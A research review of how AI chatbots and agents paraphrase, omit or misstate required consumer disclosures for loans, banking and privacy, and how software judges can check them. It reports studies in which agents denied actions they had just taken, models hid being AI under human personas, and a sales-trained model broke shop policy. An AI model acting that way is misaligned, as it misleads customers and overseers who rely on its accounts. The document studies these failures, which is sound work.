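The simplified Airbnb privacy policy implied that users actively consent to background checks, which the original did not require. Under Amazon's terms, customers who post reviews warrant that the reviews are accurate and harmless, and agree to cover Amazon's losses from certain claims. The simplified version kept most of these duties but may not have conveyed how serious they are. Another Amazon clause became "they are yours once we give them to the carrier", which leaves buyers to infer that they bear the loss if a parcel goes missing on the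 way.

These judgements come from the researchers' own reading of a few clauses, so they show how GPT-4 went wrong but not how often. The work also dates from 2023, and newer models have replaced all the ones it tested.

### What later studies found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar errors in newer models, though none of them covers the strongest models of late 2026.

The privacy examples are the easiest to compare with a loan chatbot, because the model had the full document and answered a customer's question. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and asked whether a user could opt out of data collection. The model answered yes and recommended the unsubscribe link. The policy describes unsubscribing only as a way to control how IEEE uses the data. Asked whether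 IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under EU law, the model again opened with "Yes" and left out the legal exceptions. Dewri chose these cases to illustrate the problem and did not measure how often it occurs.

A model can also score high for accuracy and still make errors. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026), four models each wrote two explanations for laypeople of 60 articles of Vietnamese law. Law students then rated the 480 explanations and counted the errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score, 4.71 out of 5, but its 120 explanations contained 196 errors, including 41 misread legal terms. GPT-4o's typical error was oversimplification, which the students recorded 48 times. An explanation could score well by getting the general rule right, so a missing exception lowered its score only slightly, even though a particular reader might need that exception.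 The models struggled most when they had to illustrate the law with an example, as a loan chatbot would have to do if it explained the late fee through an imaginary borrower.

Small models still have trouble with exceptions in 2026. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small models draft nearly 9,000 contract clauses, which a panel of other models graded. The panel found serious defects in 27% of clauses in consumer contracts, compared with 22% in contracts between businesses and 19% in contracts with governments. Typical faults were broad disclaimers and weak remedies for the customer. The study tested drafting rather than paraphrase, and people checked only about a tenth of the grades. The results still matter for disclosures because small models' low cost makes them attractive for handling millions of customer conversations.

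The largest body of evidence concerns science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about specific people became a claim about a whole category.
- A result in the past tense became a present fact.
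- A description became a recommendation.

A trial found that two doses of a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young patients. One model, summarising the trial, described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For medical articles that human experts had also summarised, the models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad claim compared with the experts' summaries. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, so overgeneralisation is not inevitable.

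The 73% figure needs careful interpretation because Peters and Chin-Yee counted any claim broader than the original as an error, whether or not the evidence justified it, and some of the broader claims were hedged. But that strict standard suits disclosures, which have to match their source. The same kind of broadening would turn the loan's "929 euros in interest if you make every payment on time" into "this loan costs 929 euros in interest".

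Simplifying scientific text can also distort its terminology and the strength of its claims, according to *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026). The paper recommends treating a model's version as a first draft for an expert to edit. A lender could have an expert edit a standard explanation before using it, but not each reply in a live chat.

### Why models drift

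Training may be part of the cause. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers have people rate its answers and adjust the model to produce more answers like those the raters preferred. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters favour confident, widely applicable answers over hedged ones, so the model learns to leave out the hedges. They did not test this explanation, and it cannot be complete, because Anthropic trains Claude on ratings too.

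A preference for short answers would have a similar effect, because conditions are easy to cut when the sentence is still complete without them. For example, "You can withdraw within 14 days" reads as a complete statement even though it leaves out the duty to repay.

Models also tend towards common phrasings, such as the "at no cost" in shops' return policies. Very few of the texts a model learned from would say that customers can cancel within two weeks but must then pay 6,000 euros.

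There is good evidence of such a pull in essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the meaning more than the students did when revising their own work, and models from different companies pushed the essays in the same direction. This happened even when the models were asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. A model asked to correct the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason. It also removed "perhaps".

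Models may also use modal verbs differently from people. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deontic Gap* that AI-generated text uses "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than comparable human writing. They compared separate texts, not rewordings, so this does not show that a model would weaken "you have to repay". It does suggest that models don't default to the ordinary spoken way of stating a duty.

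Instructions to simplify add to the pressure to drop legally important details. Readability formulas mostly reward short sentences and common words, while conditions make sentences longer and legal terms are rare, so a text can get a better score by losing the parts that matter in law. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025), a study of definitions written by models, reports that definitions in simplified language are also less likely to reflect a word's other senses. In a British mortgage, for instance, a "charge" can be a fee or the lender's claim on the house, and a borrower who learns only about the fee has missed the more important meaning.

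Telling the model to be careful does not reliably help. When Peters and Chin-Yee added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overgeneralised summary roughly doubled. Yet when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question about erasing data, GPT-4o produced a paragraph on the exceptions it had left out before. This is only one example, but the difference may be that Dewri's instruction asked for more content, while the instruction to avoid inaccuracies did not. A lender would probably get better results from "always say what the borrower must repay after withdrawing" than from "be accurate".

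### Restating and translating

A small change matters more when the model bases its next answer on it. Suppose a chatbot first explains that the borrower may withdraw within 14 days and must then repay the loan with interest within 30 days. When asked to recap, it says the borrower can withdraw within 14 days and pay the money back. Later, it says the borrower can cancel within two weeks. Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the last omits the duty to repay, the interest and the 30-day repayment deadline.

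Even if each restatement had only a 5% chance of dropping the condition, the chance that the condition survived ten restatements would be about 60% (0.95^10). This assumes that the model works only from its previous answer. If the contract is still in its input, the model can go back to the original wording, but it may not.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), Microsoft researchers measured this kind of build-up on working documents. A model edited a document and then had to undo the edit in a fresh session, so a perfect model would have restored the original. Three leading models of the time preserved 94% to 97% of the content after one round trip and 72% to 81% after ten. Results were better for computer code than for ordinary language and company earnings statements. The edits, such as splitting a financial ledger into several files and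 merging it again, were much harder than restating a few loan terms, and stronger models have come out since. But the finding that a short test was a poor guide to a long one carries over. Models that scored almost the same after two steps could be far apart after twenty.

Translation can also change a text's meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Translating through French, German or Dutch distorted the texts relatively little, while Thai distorted them most. One news item was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the second round, the car was only damaged and its value was "up to £50,000". By the tenth, the car's value had become a $50,000 fine given to a bus.

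No borrower will hear a disclosure that has been translated through Thai 100 times, and the models were small even when the study came out. But the second round is a realistic comparison for a case where a voice agent explains a loan in one language from a contract in another, and a family member's phone then translates the answer back. Restricting the model's instructions and reducing the randomness of its word choices slowed the damage.

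Mixing models did not cancel out their errors. When two models shared the French translations, they did worse than either model alone. In Thai, the pair did better than the weaker model but worse than the stronger one. This is relevant to calls in which a lender's voice agent speaks to the borrower's own assistant, which then reports back.

### When a change does no harm

Many rewordings are safe. Replacing "10.0%" with "10%", or "36 months" with "three years", loses nothing that a borrower would use. Some changes even correct a misunderstanding that the official wording can cause, such as the common belief that the APR applies to the original loan amount throughout. A chatbot that adds "that comes to 929 euros in interest, because your debt shrinks with each payment" departs from the required text but tells the borrower something true that the text doesn't make clear.

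A softer tone can also help. British lenders say default notices frighten borrowers. If so, a calmer letter might persuade more of them to call, provided it still states what they owe and when they must pay.

Sometimes the original is badly written. Arbel found that logical flaws in Yahoo's privacy terms limited how much a simplification could achieve. Spotify's terms made uninstalling the app the customer's only remedy, then capped compensation, which would be pointless if the customer couldn't claim any. A model that combines these terms into one simple sentence may give the customer a clearer answer than the contract supports. Pointing out the contradiction would be more useful.

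Arbel and Becher defend simplification mainly by arguing that most people would otherwise read nothing. For a streaming subscription, a summary with a few mistakes may well be better than an unread contract. The argument is weaker for a loan, where the law already requires the main costs to be on one page and a mistake about repayment can cost thousands of euros. It is also weaker when the lender's model writes the summary, because the lender then chooses what to simplify.

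Whether a paraphrase makes terms sound better or worse for the consumer does not reliably predict whether it will cause harm. Telling a borrower that the lender "will" charge a late fee, when the contract says it "may", overstates the burden and might even encourage punctual payment. The Netflix summary also made the consumer's position sound worse than it was, but a subscriber who believed it would give up a refund the law allowed.

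People with legal training do not always agree on which changes are harmless. Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms, and five law students scored from 1 to 10 how well each version preserved the legal meaning. In Baral's reanalysis, three students gave an average score of 7.6 and the other two gave an average of 4.3. On 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. The students saw each passage without the rest of the policy, which probably increased their disagreement, but a borrower reading a chatbot's answer has even less information.

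## When do models leave a required disclosure out?

An omission is a required item that the consumer never receives, or receives only after the decision it should have informed. A borrower can compare a bad paraphrase with the form, but if a chatbot never mentions the late fee, the borrower has nothing to compare and no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Paper forms rarely leave out a required disclosure, because the late fee is printed whether or not anyone asks about it. In a conversation, an event triggers the duty to disclose, such as when a caller confirms that they are the debtor, a customer reports an error at a cash machine, or a borrower says they are ready to sign. The model has to recognise the event, connect it with a rule that may be thousands of words earlier in its input, and give the disclosure before the conversation moves on. Customers often make an omission more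 likely by asking to skip ahead. When a borrower writes "I'm on my lunch break, just show me where to sign", the most obliging reply is to send the link without the disclosure.

A correct disclosure can also be useless if it comes too late. A borrower who first learns of the 10.0% APR the day after signing can still withdraw, but that is little help if they have already spent the money on a used car.

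### Eight items at 99% each

Suppose a lender wants its chatbot to state eight things before anyone agrees to the example loan: the lender's name, the amount, the duration, the borrowing rate, the APR, the total payable, the late fee and the right to withdraw. Suppose also that the chatbot delivers each item 99% of the time, and that missing one item makes it no more likely to miss another. The chance that all eight arrive is:

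0.99^8 = 0.923

About 7.7% of conversations would therefore lack at least one required item. With 100,000 conversations a year, that is about 7,700 borrowers. To cut that share to 1%, the chatbot would have to deliver each item about 99.87% of the time.

Omissions probably cluster, because a borrower who ends the conversation early misses several disclosures at once. Clustering reduces the number of borrowers affected but increases the harm to each. For example, if each of the eight disclosures were omitted 1% of the time, and always in the same conversations, only 1% of borrowers would be affected, but they would hear none of the eight.

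By the same arithmetic, an employee who covers each item 97% of the time leaves something out in 22% of calls, so a chatbot that covers each item 99% of the time would do clearly better.

### Raising a matter that nobody asked about

Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right moment prospective memory. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for it. In each test, the user mentions a fact early in a chat, talks about other things, and then says something that makes the fact matter. For example, if a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and later says they have arrived, a good reply reminds them about the cello.

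In a harder version, the user adds an unrelated request to the message that should prompt the reminder. In a third version, the user has already dealt with the problem, so the model should not bring it up.

| Model | Gave the reminder | Gave it despite another request | Stayed silent when no reminder was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
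| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning, with 40,000 tokens of context | 93% | 78% | 40% |

When Zhang and colleagues asked directly about a fact from early in the conversation, leading models answered almost perfectly, even after 100,000 tokens. The models could still retrieve the fact, but they did not reliably mention it when the relevant event occurred. A lender that tests its chatbot by asking "Is there a late fee?" will therefore learn little about whether the chatbot mentions the fee unprompted.

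The models that gave the most reminders also gave the most needless ones. Needless reminders add to the overload that Ben-Shahar describes, though a business might accept that trade-off because an extra disclosure looks harmless.

These tests are harder than a lender's task in one respect, because the user never asked for a reminder, whereas a lender can write the duty into the model's instructions. But models sometimes fail to follow explicit instructions too. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that when models were solving school-level maths problems, compliance with an instruction to end the response in a particular way fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points for o4-mini and Llama 3.3. Compliance with bans on certain words hardly fell. If the pattern carries over, a chatbot will more reliably avoid a forbidden promise than include a required sentence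 at the end of a call.

### Private notes and public silence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply, usually where the customer can't see it. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra reasoning prevents omissions, using simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone service. They gave five models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a tool for writing private notes, and in some runs made them use it before every step.

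The notes helped in some settings and hurt in others. With the notes, GPT-4.1's chance of solving the same shop task on both of two attempts fell from 63% to 52%.

One shop conversation shows how notes can fail to help. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop could only cancel whole orders. Without notes, GPT-4o explained this, and the customer kept the order. When it had to write notes, GPT-4o recorded what the customer wanted and which details to confirm, then asked for the reason for cancelling. It never mentioned that the other items would also be cancelled, and the customer agreed.

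To find out whether the missing information mattered, Li and colleagues ran an experiment on failed conversations by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1:

1. They paired each failed conversation with a successful one on the same task.
2. They found the customer's last decision before the agent first changed the shop's or airline's records.
3. They identified what the successful agent had disclosed at that point and the failed agent had not.
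4. A model rewrote the failed reply to include the missing information, and the conversation continued from there.

When the agent's first change to the records had been wrong, inserting the information led to the right change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when the reply was only made longer. The disclosure therefore affected what the agent did next, because the customer answered differently or because the agent now had the fact in the conversation.

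The effect on the whole task was much smaller, with about 20% of conversations ending successfully after the insertion, compared with 19% after padding. Most failures evidently had other causes as well.

Inserting material from the failed agent's own notes worked about as well as padding (6.5%). This suggests that the notes often lacked the useful fact, so the model may not have been withholding something it had worked out. It had the shop's policy in its input but neither wrote down the relevant rule nor passed it on. The most common omissions were rules that limited the customer's choices and corrections of the customer's mistakes. The duty to repay after withdrawing is a rule of the first kind for a borrower.

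A short instruction to disclose relevant facts, rules and consequences before asking for a decision raised GPT-4o's success rate with notes from 52% to 58%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59% to 63%. Without notes, the gains were under three percentage points. Both models are old by late 2026, and a third model played the customers, so the size of these effects may differ with newer models and real customers.

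### A simulated bank under EU rules

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) uses a setting closer to consumer credit. The "harness" is the software around a model that determines what the model sees and what it can do. Huyut, who works for a bank, created a fictional bank with a 40-section manual. Many of the manual's rules paraphrase EU law, and some are stricter than the law.

Huyut chose four mid-sized open-weight models that a bank could run on its own premises (two from DeepSeek, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family) and switched their reasoning off. Each model handled 156 cases under each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A program scored each conversation from the log of actions and the messages sent.

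One rule barred the agent from starting a loan application until the customer had stated the correct APR. The EU directive only requires the lender to provide the APR, so this rule is a stricter test of whether the disclosure reached the customer. The agents handled 98% to 100% of these cases correctly under four of the harnesses, but only 88% under the fifth, where the manual was not in the model's input and the agent had to search for the relevant section. Under that harness, the figure for the rule on customers in financial difficulty also fell, from 100% to 84%.

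The search tool matched keywords and returned two sections at a time. When it missed every relevant section, the agents broke a rule in 17.1% of conversations, compared with 10.3% when it found at least one. Better search would help, but the weakness is partly inherent, because a message like "they've cut my shifts" shares no words with a section headed "financial difficulty". Similarly, in TriggerBench's GPT-4.1 tests, a system that searched past messages scored 52% overall, while the model with the whole chat in its input scored 60%.

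The agents did much worse on the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, getting 67% to 71% of cases right with every harness. Customers gave the date they had signed, and the models often miscounted the days or overlooked the manual's ban on handling mortgages. The most common mistake was processing a withdrawal that the manual did not allow. Miscounting is more a calculation error than an omission, and ordinary code can count days. But a model that miscounts could also tell a borrower on day 13 that the right has expired, which is as bad as never mentioning the right.

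The agents broke a rule in 287 conversations. In 26% of these, two LLM judges (models used to check another model's output) agreed that the agent had denied doing what it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal, the customer pleaded for an exception, and the agent replied that the withdrawal period had expired and it could not help. With the example loan, the borrower would think the loan was still running while the repayment deadline was approaching.

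The 26% is approximate. Huyut scripted the customer's plea in advance, and the plea assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the denial. In some cases the cause was the order in which the model wrote its output. Under one harness, it listed its actions before writing its message, then corrected its date arithmetic halfway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list. Whatever the cause, anyone who read only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal.

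Huyut also put the agents under pressure. Customers said they were in a hurry and threatened to move their accounts, and Huyut told the agents in their instructions that the bank would judge them on satisfaction and sales. Violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, too little to rule out chance. That is mildly reassuring, though a line about targets in the instructions influences a model much less than training it to sell.

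### The right result without the required notice

Suppose a customer phones a US bank to report an unauthorised payment. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a bank that wants written confirmation must say so during the call and give the address. If the confirmation doesn't arrive within ten business days, the bank need not credit the account while it investigates. An AI agent can file the dispute correctly without telling the customer that written confirmation is required.

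*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks of this kind in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Seven models attempted each task with a simulated customer. A program checked the order of steps, and an LLM judge checked what the agent told the customer.

The agents reached the right result in 582 of 840 runs, but in 466 of those (80%) they broke at least one process rule. The gap was widest in banking, where 94% of runs ended with the right result but fewer than 6% also followed the process.

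One failed check fails the whole run, so small misses compound as they do in the eight-item example, and the failure rate does not mean that agents skip four disclosures out of five. If every task had eight independent checks, an agent that met each one 82% of the time would fail about 80% of its runs. Some of the checks also came from ordinary company procedure. One required agents to read an insurance policy summary before checking whether the caller had authority to report a claim, and agents broke it in 47 of the 466 runs.

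In one insurance run, the agent gave the required notices for a draft request, then corrected the draft and did not properly carry the notices over to the version the customer confirmed. A simple checklist could easily miss this omission. A loan chatbot could make the same mistake. If it tells a borrower that the total is 6,929 euros and the borrower then switches from 36 months to 48, that figure is about 320 euros too low, but the lender's log still shows that the chatbot disclosed a total.

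A model limited to approved wording can still leave a disclosure out. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a debt-collection voice agent that can speak only sentences its client has approved. It cannot paraphrase badly, but it can skip a sentence or say it at the wrong time. The order matters under Thai law, because a collector must not reveal the debt until it knows it is speaking to the debtor, and must then give its own name, the creditor's name and the amount.

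The company tested a small model on 43 scripted calls. Before training, the model passed 97% to 100% of the checks that depended on following the conversation, such as recording what the caller had said, but only 67% to 71% of those that depended on the written procedure. Fine-tuning on 2,506 conversations raised the procedural score to between 93% and 100% and the number of calls with no failures from 15 to 40. An untrained model three times the size completed 37 calls with no failures. The test set is small and the company was testing its own system, but the large gap before training suggests that a model that follows a conversation well may still miss required steps.

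### A sales agent on 100 live websites

Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, run from May to September 2026. Some visitors saw no sales agent. Others could chat with Javo, a product of Tannenbaum's own company, or with a GPT-5.2 agent behind the same interface. On 20 sites, some visitors could chat with the site's human staff.

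Auditors reviewed 2,000 conversations from each agent without knowing which agent they were reading. They found claims that the shop's data did not support in 0.15% of Javo's audited messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. A typical conversation had six to eight messages, so if the agent wrote half of them, roughly 0.6% of Javo's conversations and 1.7% of GPT-5.2's would contain such a claim. A filter had already checked prices, discounts and policy statements against the shop's data before customers saw the messages, so the models' raw output may well have contained more unsupported claims.

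Unsupported claims are things an agent adds, so counting them reveals little about what it leaves out. The auditors did check for one omission, the failure to answer clearly when a visitor asks whether they are talking to a bot, but Tannenbaum gives no rate for it. There is also no error rate for human staff, although the auditors reviewed 1,000 human conversations too.

None of the simulated experiments tested human staff on the same tasks. In the trial, Javo converted about the same share of the people it chatted with as human staff did (11.26% against 11.20%), at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. It is unknown whether Javo left out more or less of the required disclosures than they did. A bank or debt collector with recorded calls could find out for its own staff by scoring people and software against the same checklist, and it should do so before claiming that either is better.

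Tannenbaum's training experiments suggest that teaching a model to sell can make it worse at following rules unless it is also trained to follow them. The company trained one version of Javo without the examples that taught it to respect shop policy, offer only authorised discounts and admit to being an AI. This version scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, about the same as the full version's 7.01. But on a separate test of retail tasks with strict policies, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training.

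### Does the bot admit to being a bot?

Some businesses have a reason not to disclose that they use a bot. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient staff, but disclosing the bot at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. This effect may have shrunk as people got used to chatbots. Javo introduced itself as an AI and still matched human staff, though mostly in selling things other than loans.

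Several laws require a bot to identify itself, and the safest way to comply is a fixed notice at the start of the chat. On a phone call, or when the notice fails to appear, disclosure depends on the model's own answer. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested these answers at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, direct questions such as "Are you a human?" and varied the models' instructions.

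When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most of the six models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions gave them a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When told not to say they were AI under any circumstance, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding the conflicting instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" still left the rate under 25%.

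A bank is unlikely to order its agent to lie, but it could easily give the agent a human name and a cheerful personality. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen open-weight models playing professionals, including a financial adviser. The models answered four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. Without a persona, they mentioned being AI in 99.8% of responses. When playing a financial adviser who had helped hundreds of clients, they did so in 35% of answers to the first question and 60% of answers overall.

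These questions did not directly ask whether the speaker was a bot, so the failures are less blatant than those Gausen and colleagues found. They still matter for advice, because a borrower who asks "How do you know this is a good rate?" and hears about years of client work has been misled about why they should trust the answer.

Diep then tried to raise disclosure for the worst persona, a neurosurgeon, by adding a sentence to its instructions. "Always prioritize honesty" raised the rate only from 23% to 26%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 67%. As with paraphrase, naming what to disclose did more than a general appeal to good conduct. For some models, though, the more specific sentence made no difference or lowered the rate.

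### What the strongest models might change

The models in these experiments were not the strongest available in December 2026. The most capable models that talked to customers were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and glm-5.1. Yu and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Astra, but only as an alternative judge.

Models will probably simply forget disclosures less often in the future. When given a competing request, GPT-4o kept 22% of reminders and GPT-5.2 kept 92%. In CXBench, GPT-4o mini passed both the result and the process checks in 2.5% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 21%. A model that can reason before it answers should easily count 14 days from a date.

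Greater ability doesn't necessarily prevent omissions that follow from a model's instructions. A model that conceals that it is an AI because a business gave it a human persona is doing what the business asked, and a model that follows instructions better could conceal this more consistently. Only the developer's training or the business's own instructions can change that. Greater ability also doesn't settle what a model should do when a customer says to skip the details, because the model then has to choose between pleasing the customer and delivering the disclosure.

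Many businesses will not use the strongest model. Huyut's simulated bank could not use foreign services because of data rules. The Thai collector's agent has to run on a single graphics processor at the client's site and reply in about a second, so its developers chose a model with only 9 billion parameters. The results for small models are the relevant ones for a company in that position.

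## Can software verify that a generated disclosure is accurate and complete?

A lender with 100,000 chatbot conversations a year cannot have its staff read them all, so it will want software to do most of the checking. The software can check each message before the customer sees it, in time to correct errors, or check transcripts afterwards to measure how often errors occur.

Suppose the chatbot sends this message just before a borrower signs for the 6,000 euro loan: "Example Bank would lend you 6,000 euros for 36 months at 0.8% a month, an APR of 9.6%. You'd pay 192.48 euros a month and 6,929.28 euros in all. You can withdraw within 14 days at no cost."

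The message gives the American APR instead of the European 10.0%, wrongly calls withdrawal free, and leaves out the 25-euro late fee. This section starts with the strictest comparison of text, moves to looser readings of its meaning, and ends with formal logic, which relies on the other methods for its input.

| Method | Wrong APR | "At no cost" | Missing late fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Rejects the whole message | Rejects the whole message | Rejects the whole message |
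| Comparing figures with records | Yes | No | Only if the program expects a fee |
| Testing each claim against the contract | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLM judge, asked whether anything is wrong | Probably | Probably | Often not |
| Formal logic | Yes, if the software reads the figure correctly | Only if someone wrote a rule about it | Yes, if the software reads the message correctly |

### Exact matching

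An exact matching program checks whether the message is the same as an approved text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. It would reject the message above, but it would also reject a perfect paraphrase, so it cannot check a freely generated message as a whole.

Software works well for checking the parts of a disclosure that the law fixes. A program can confirm that an American loan document contains the words "finance charge", that a shop's order button has a permitted label, or that a voice agent spoke a sentence from a catalogue of approved ones. These checks take little computing power and always produce the same result for the same input. If the log records times, the program can also confirm that the text came before the signature.

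A program that checks for the approved wording misses whatever surrounds it. If the chatbot gives the approved sentence about withdrawing and adds "so there's no risk in signing today", the approved sentence still matches. On a phone call, the program can only compare a transcript, which may contain errors.

### Figures and dates against the records

A looser program finds each number in the message, works out what it refers to, checks it against the lender's accounts system, and lists any mismatches. Here it would flag the 9.6% but not "at no cost", which contains no number. It would detect the missing late fee only if it started from a list of the figures the message should contain.

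Software can have trouble telling what a number refers to, especially in speech. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work for the vendor Veris AI, tested voice agents on simulated calls about electricity bills. An agent may read out a payment of $65.52 as "sixty-five fifty-two", and the paper's checking program sometimes mistook a postal code for a quantity, or the number of payments for the number of months. Nobody would notice the second mistake on the example loan, where both numbers are 36.

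They also ran LLMs on the same 744 checks, telling them which value to look for, how much error to allow and which part of the call to read. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra agreed with the program on 99.1% of the checks. The researchers reviewed the cases where this model or a second one disagreed with the program, and found that the LLM was right in 7 and the program in 8. All the program's errors came from parsing speech, while the LLMs missed evidence or gave inconsistent verdicts. This is encouraging for narrow checks, though the program and the LLMs could have made the same mistake on some checks where they agreed.

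Checking a disclosure against records also requires using the right record. In three of the test's tasks, the caller was behind on an instalment plan but had no unpaid bill. The account tool counted only unpaid bills, so it returned zero, and the agents reported that figure to the caller. A program that compared the agents' words with the same field would have missed the error.

### One claim at a time

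Software can check words as well as numbers by splitting the message into single claims and testing each one against the contract. Researchers call this an entailment test. It determines whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The example message contains nine claims, including "the borrower can withdraw within 14 days" and "withdrawing costs nothing". These two need separate tests because the contract supports the first and contradicts the second.

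The method needs the contract itself as an input. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of how checking without the source can fail. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its documents did not allow it to say. An LLM judge that saw only this reply found no fault in three attempts. When the judge also saw the documents, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A loan chatbot that says it can't find a late fee would look just as careful to a judge without the contract.

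Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI company Hosho, compared how well three judges detected faulty items with and without the source. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The best score without the source was 0.587, and the worst score with it was 0.775. A judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not close the gap.

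In a test of checking news summaries, giving the judge the source article improved its precision, but adding a correct summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. By analogy, a lender should probably test its chatbot against the contract rather than its own approved explanation of it. The judge does not need much of the source, because the most relevant 11% kept 98% of the benefit in finding errors.

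The entailment test does not require a large language model. In text that stayed close to its source, a small entailment model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword the source, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.522. Explaining a loan in friendly language, as a chatbot would, is closer to summarising, so the small model may fail on the explanations a lender most needs to check.

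Even a perfect entailment test would pass a message that left out the late fee, because it checks only the claims in the message.

### An LLM judge

An LLM judge takes the conversation, the contract and the rules in ordinary language, and returns a verdict with reasons. Unlike the other methods, it can assess whether an explanation as a whole was misleading. Given the contract, a good judge would probably catch both the 9.6% and "at no cost".

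In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 318 simulated calls to airline, healthcare and insurance contact centres. They secretly replaced some of the agent's instructions with wrong ones, so they knew which reply broke which rule. They also favoured violations that an earlier judge had missed, which made the test harder than a sample of ordinary calls would be.

The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, flagged 91% to 95% of the violations, depending on the industry. But it named the right rule and gave the right verdict for every one of the agent's replies in only 49% to 57% of calls, which typically had about 17 turns.

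GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violations. Most of its mistakes came from matching a reply to the wrong rule. It also demanded exact wording where the rules allowed a paraphrase. For a lender, that would mean treating prescribed content as prescribed wording. At other times it was too lenient and overlooked plainly missing actions, such as a request to upload a document. A much smaller model that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,400 examples outperformed GPT-5 on both violations and whole calls, which is useful for a bank that cannot send customer data to an outside service.

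A lender should check any automated judge against human reviewers before relying on it. In the FCA's 2025 pilots with simplified financial terms, automated scores agreed only weakly with human ones.

Letting the chatbot rewrite its reply whenever the judge reports a problem is also risky. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers were meant to follow, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without any feedback, and to 90% when it was given a correct list of its failures.

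### Formal logic

A lender can also turn its duties into formulas that a program can apply without any judgement. For the example loan, the main rule could be:

signed(t) → for every required item i, there is a time s < t such that disclosed(i, v, s) and v = contract(i)

In words, if the borrower signs at time t, the chatbot must already have disclosed every required item, with the same value v as in the contract. A program checks this rule against a list of facts about the conversation and either confirms that the rule holds or identifies the item that breaks it. In the example message, it would flag the late fee, which the chatbot did not disclose, and the APR, which differs from the one in the contract. It would also reject a total that was out of date because the borrower had changed the length of the loan.

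The software's answer is certain only if two translations are right. The first turns the law into formulas, which is easy for "the form states the APR" and very hard for "plain and intelligible language". Meyer and colleagues wrote their electricity company's policy as a program that computes the correct result of each request, and they warn that it simplifies Pennsylvania's rules. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) applies automated reasoning to consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where legal language is also hard to put into logic.

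The other translation turns the conversation into facts such as disclosed(late fee, 25 euros, 12:04). An LLM usually has to do this, and if it wrongly records the fee as disclosed, the program will certify a faulty conversation. The guarantee therefore depends on the LLM noticing when something is missing.

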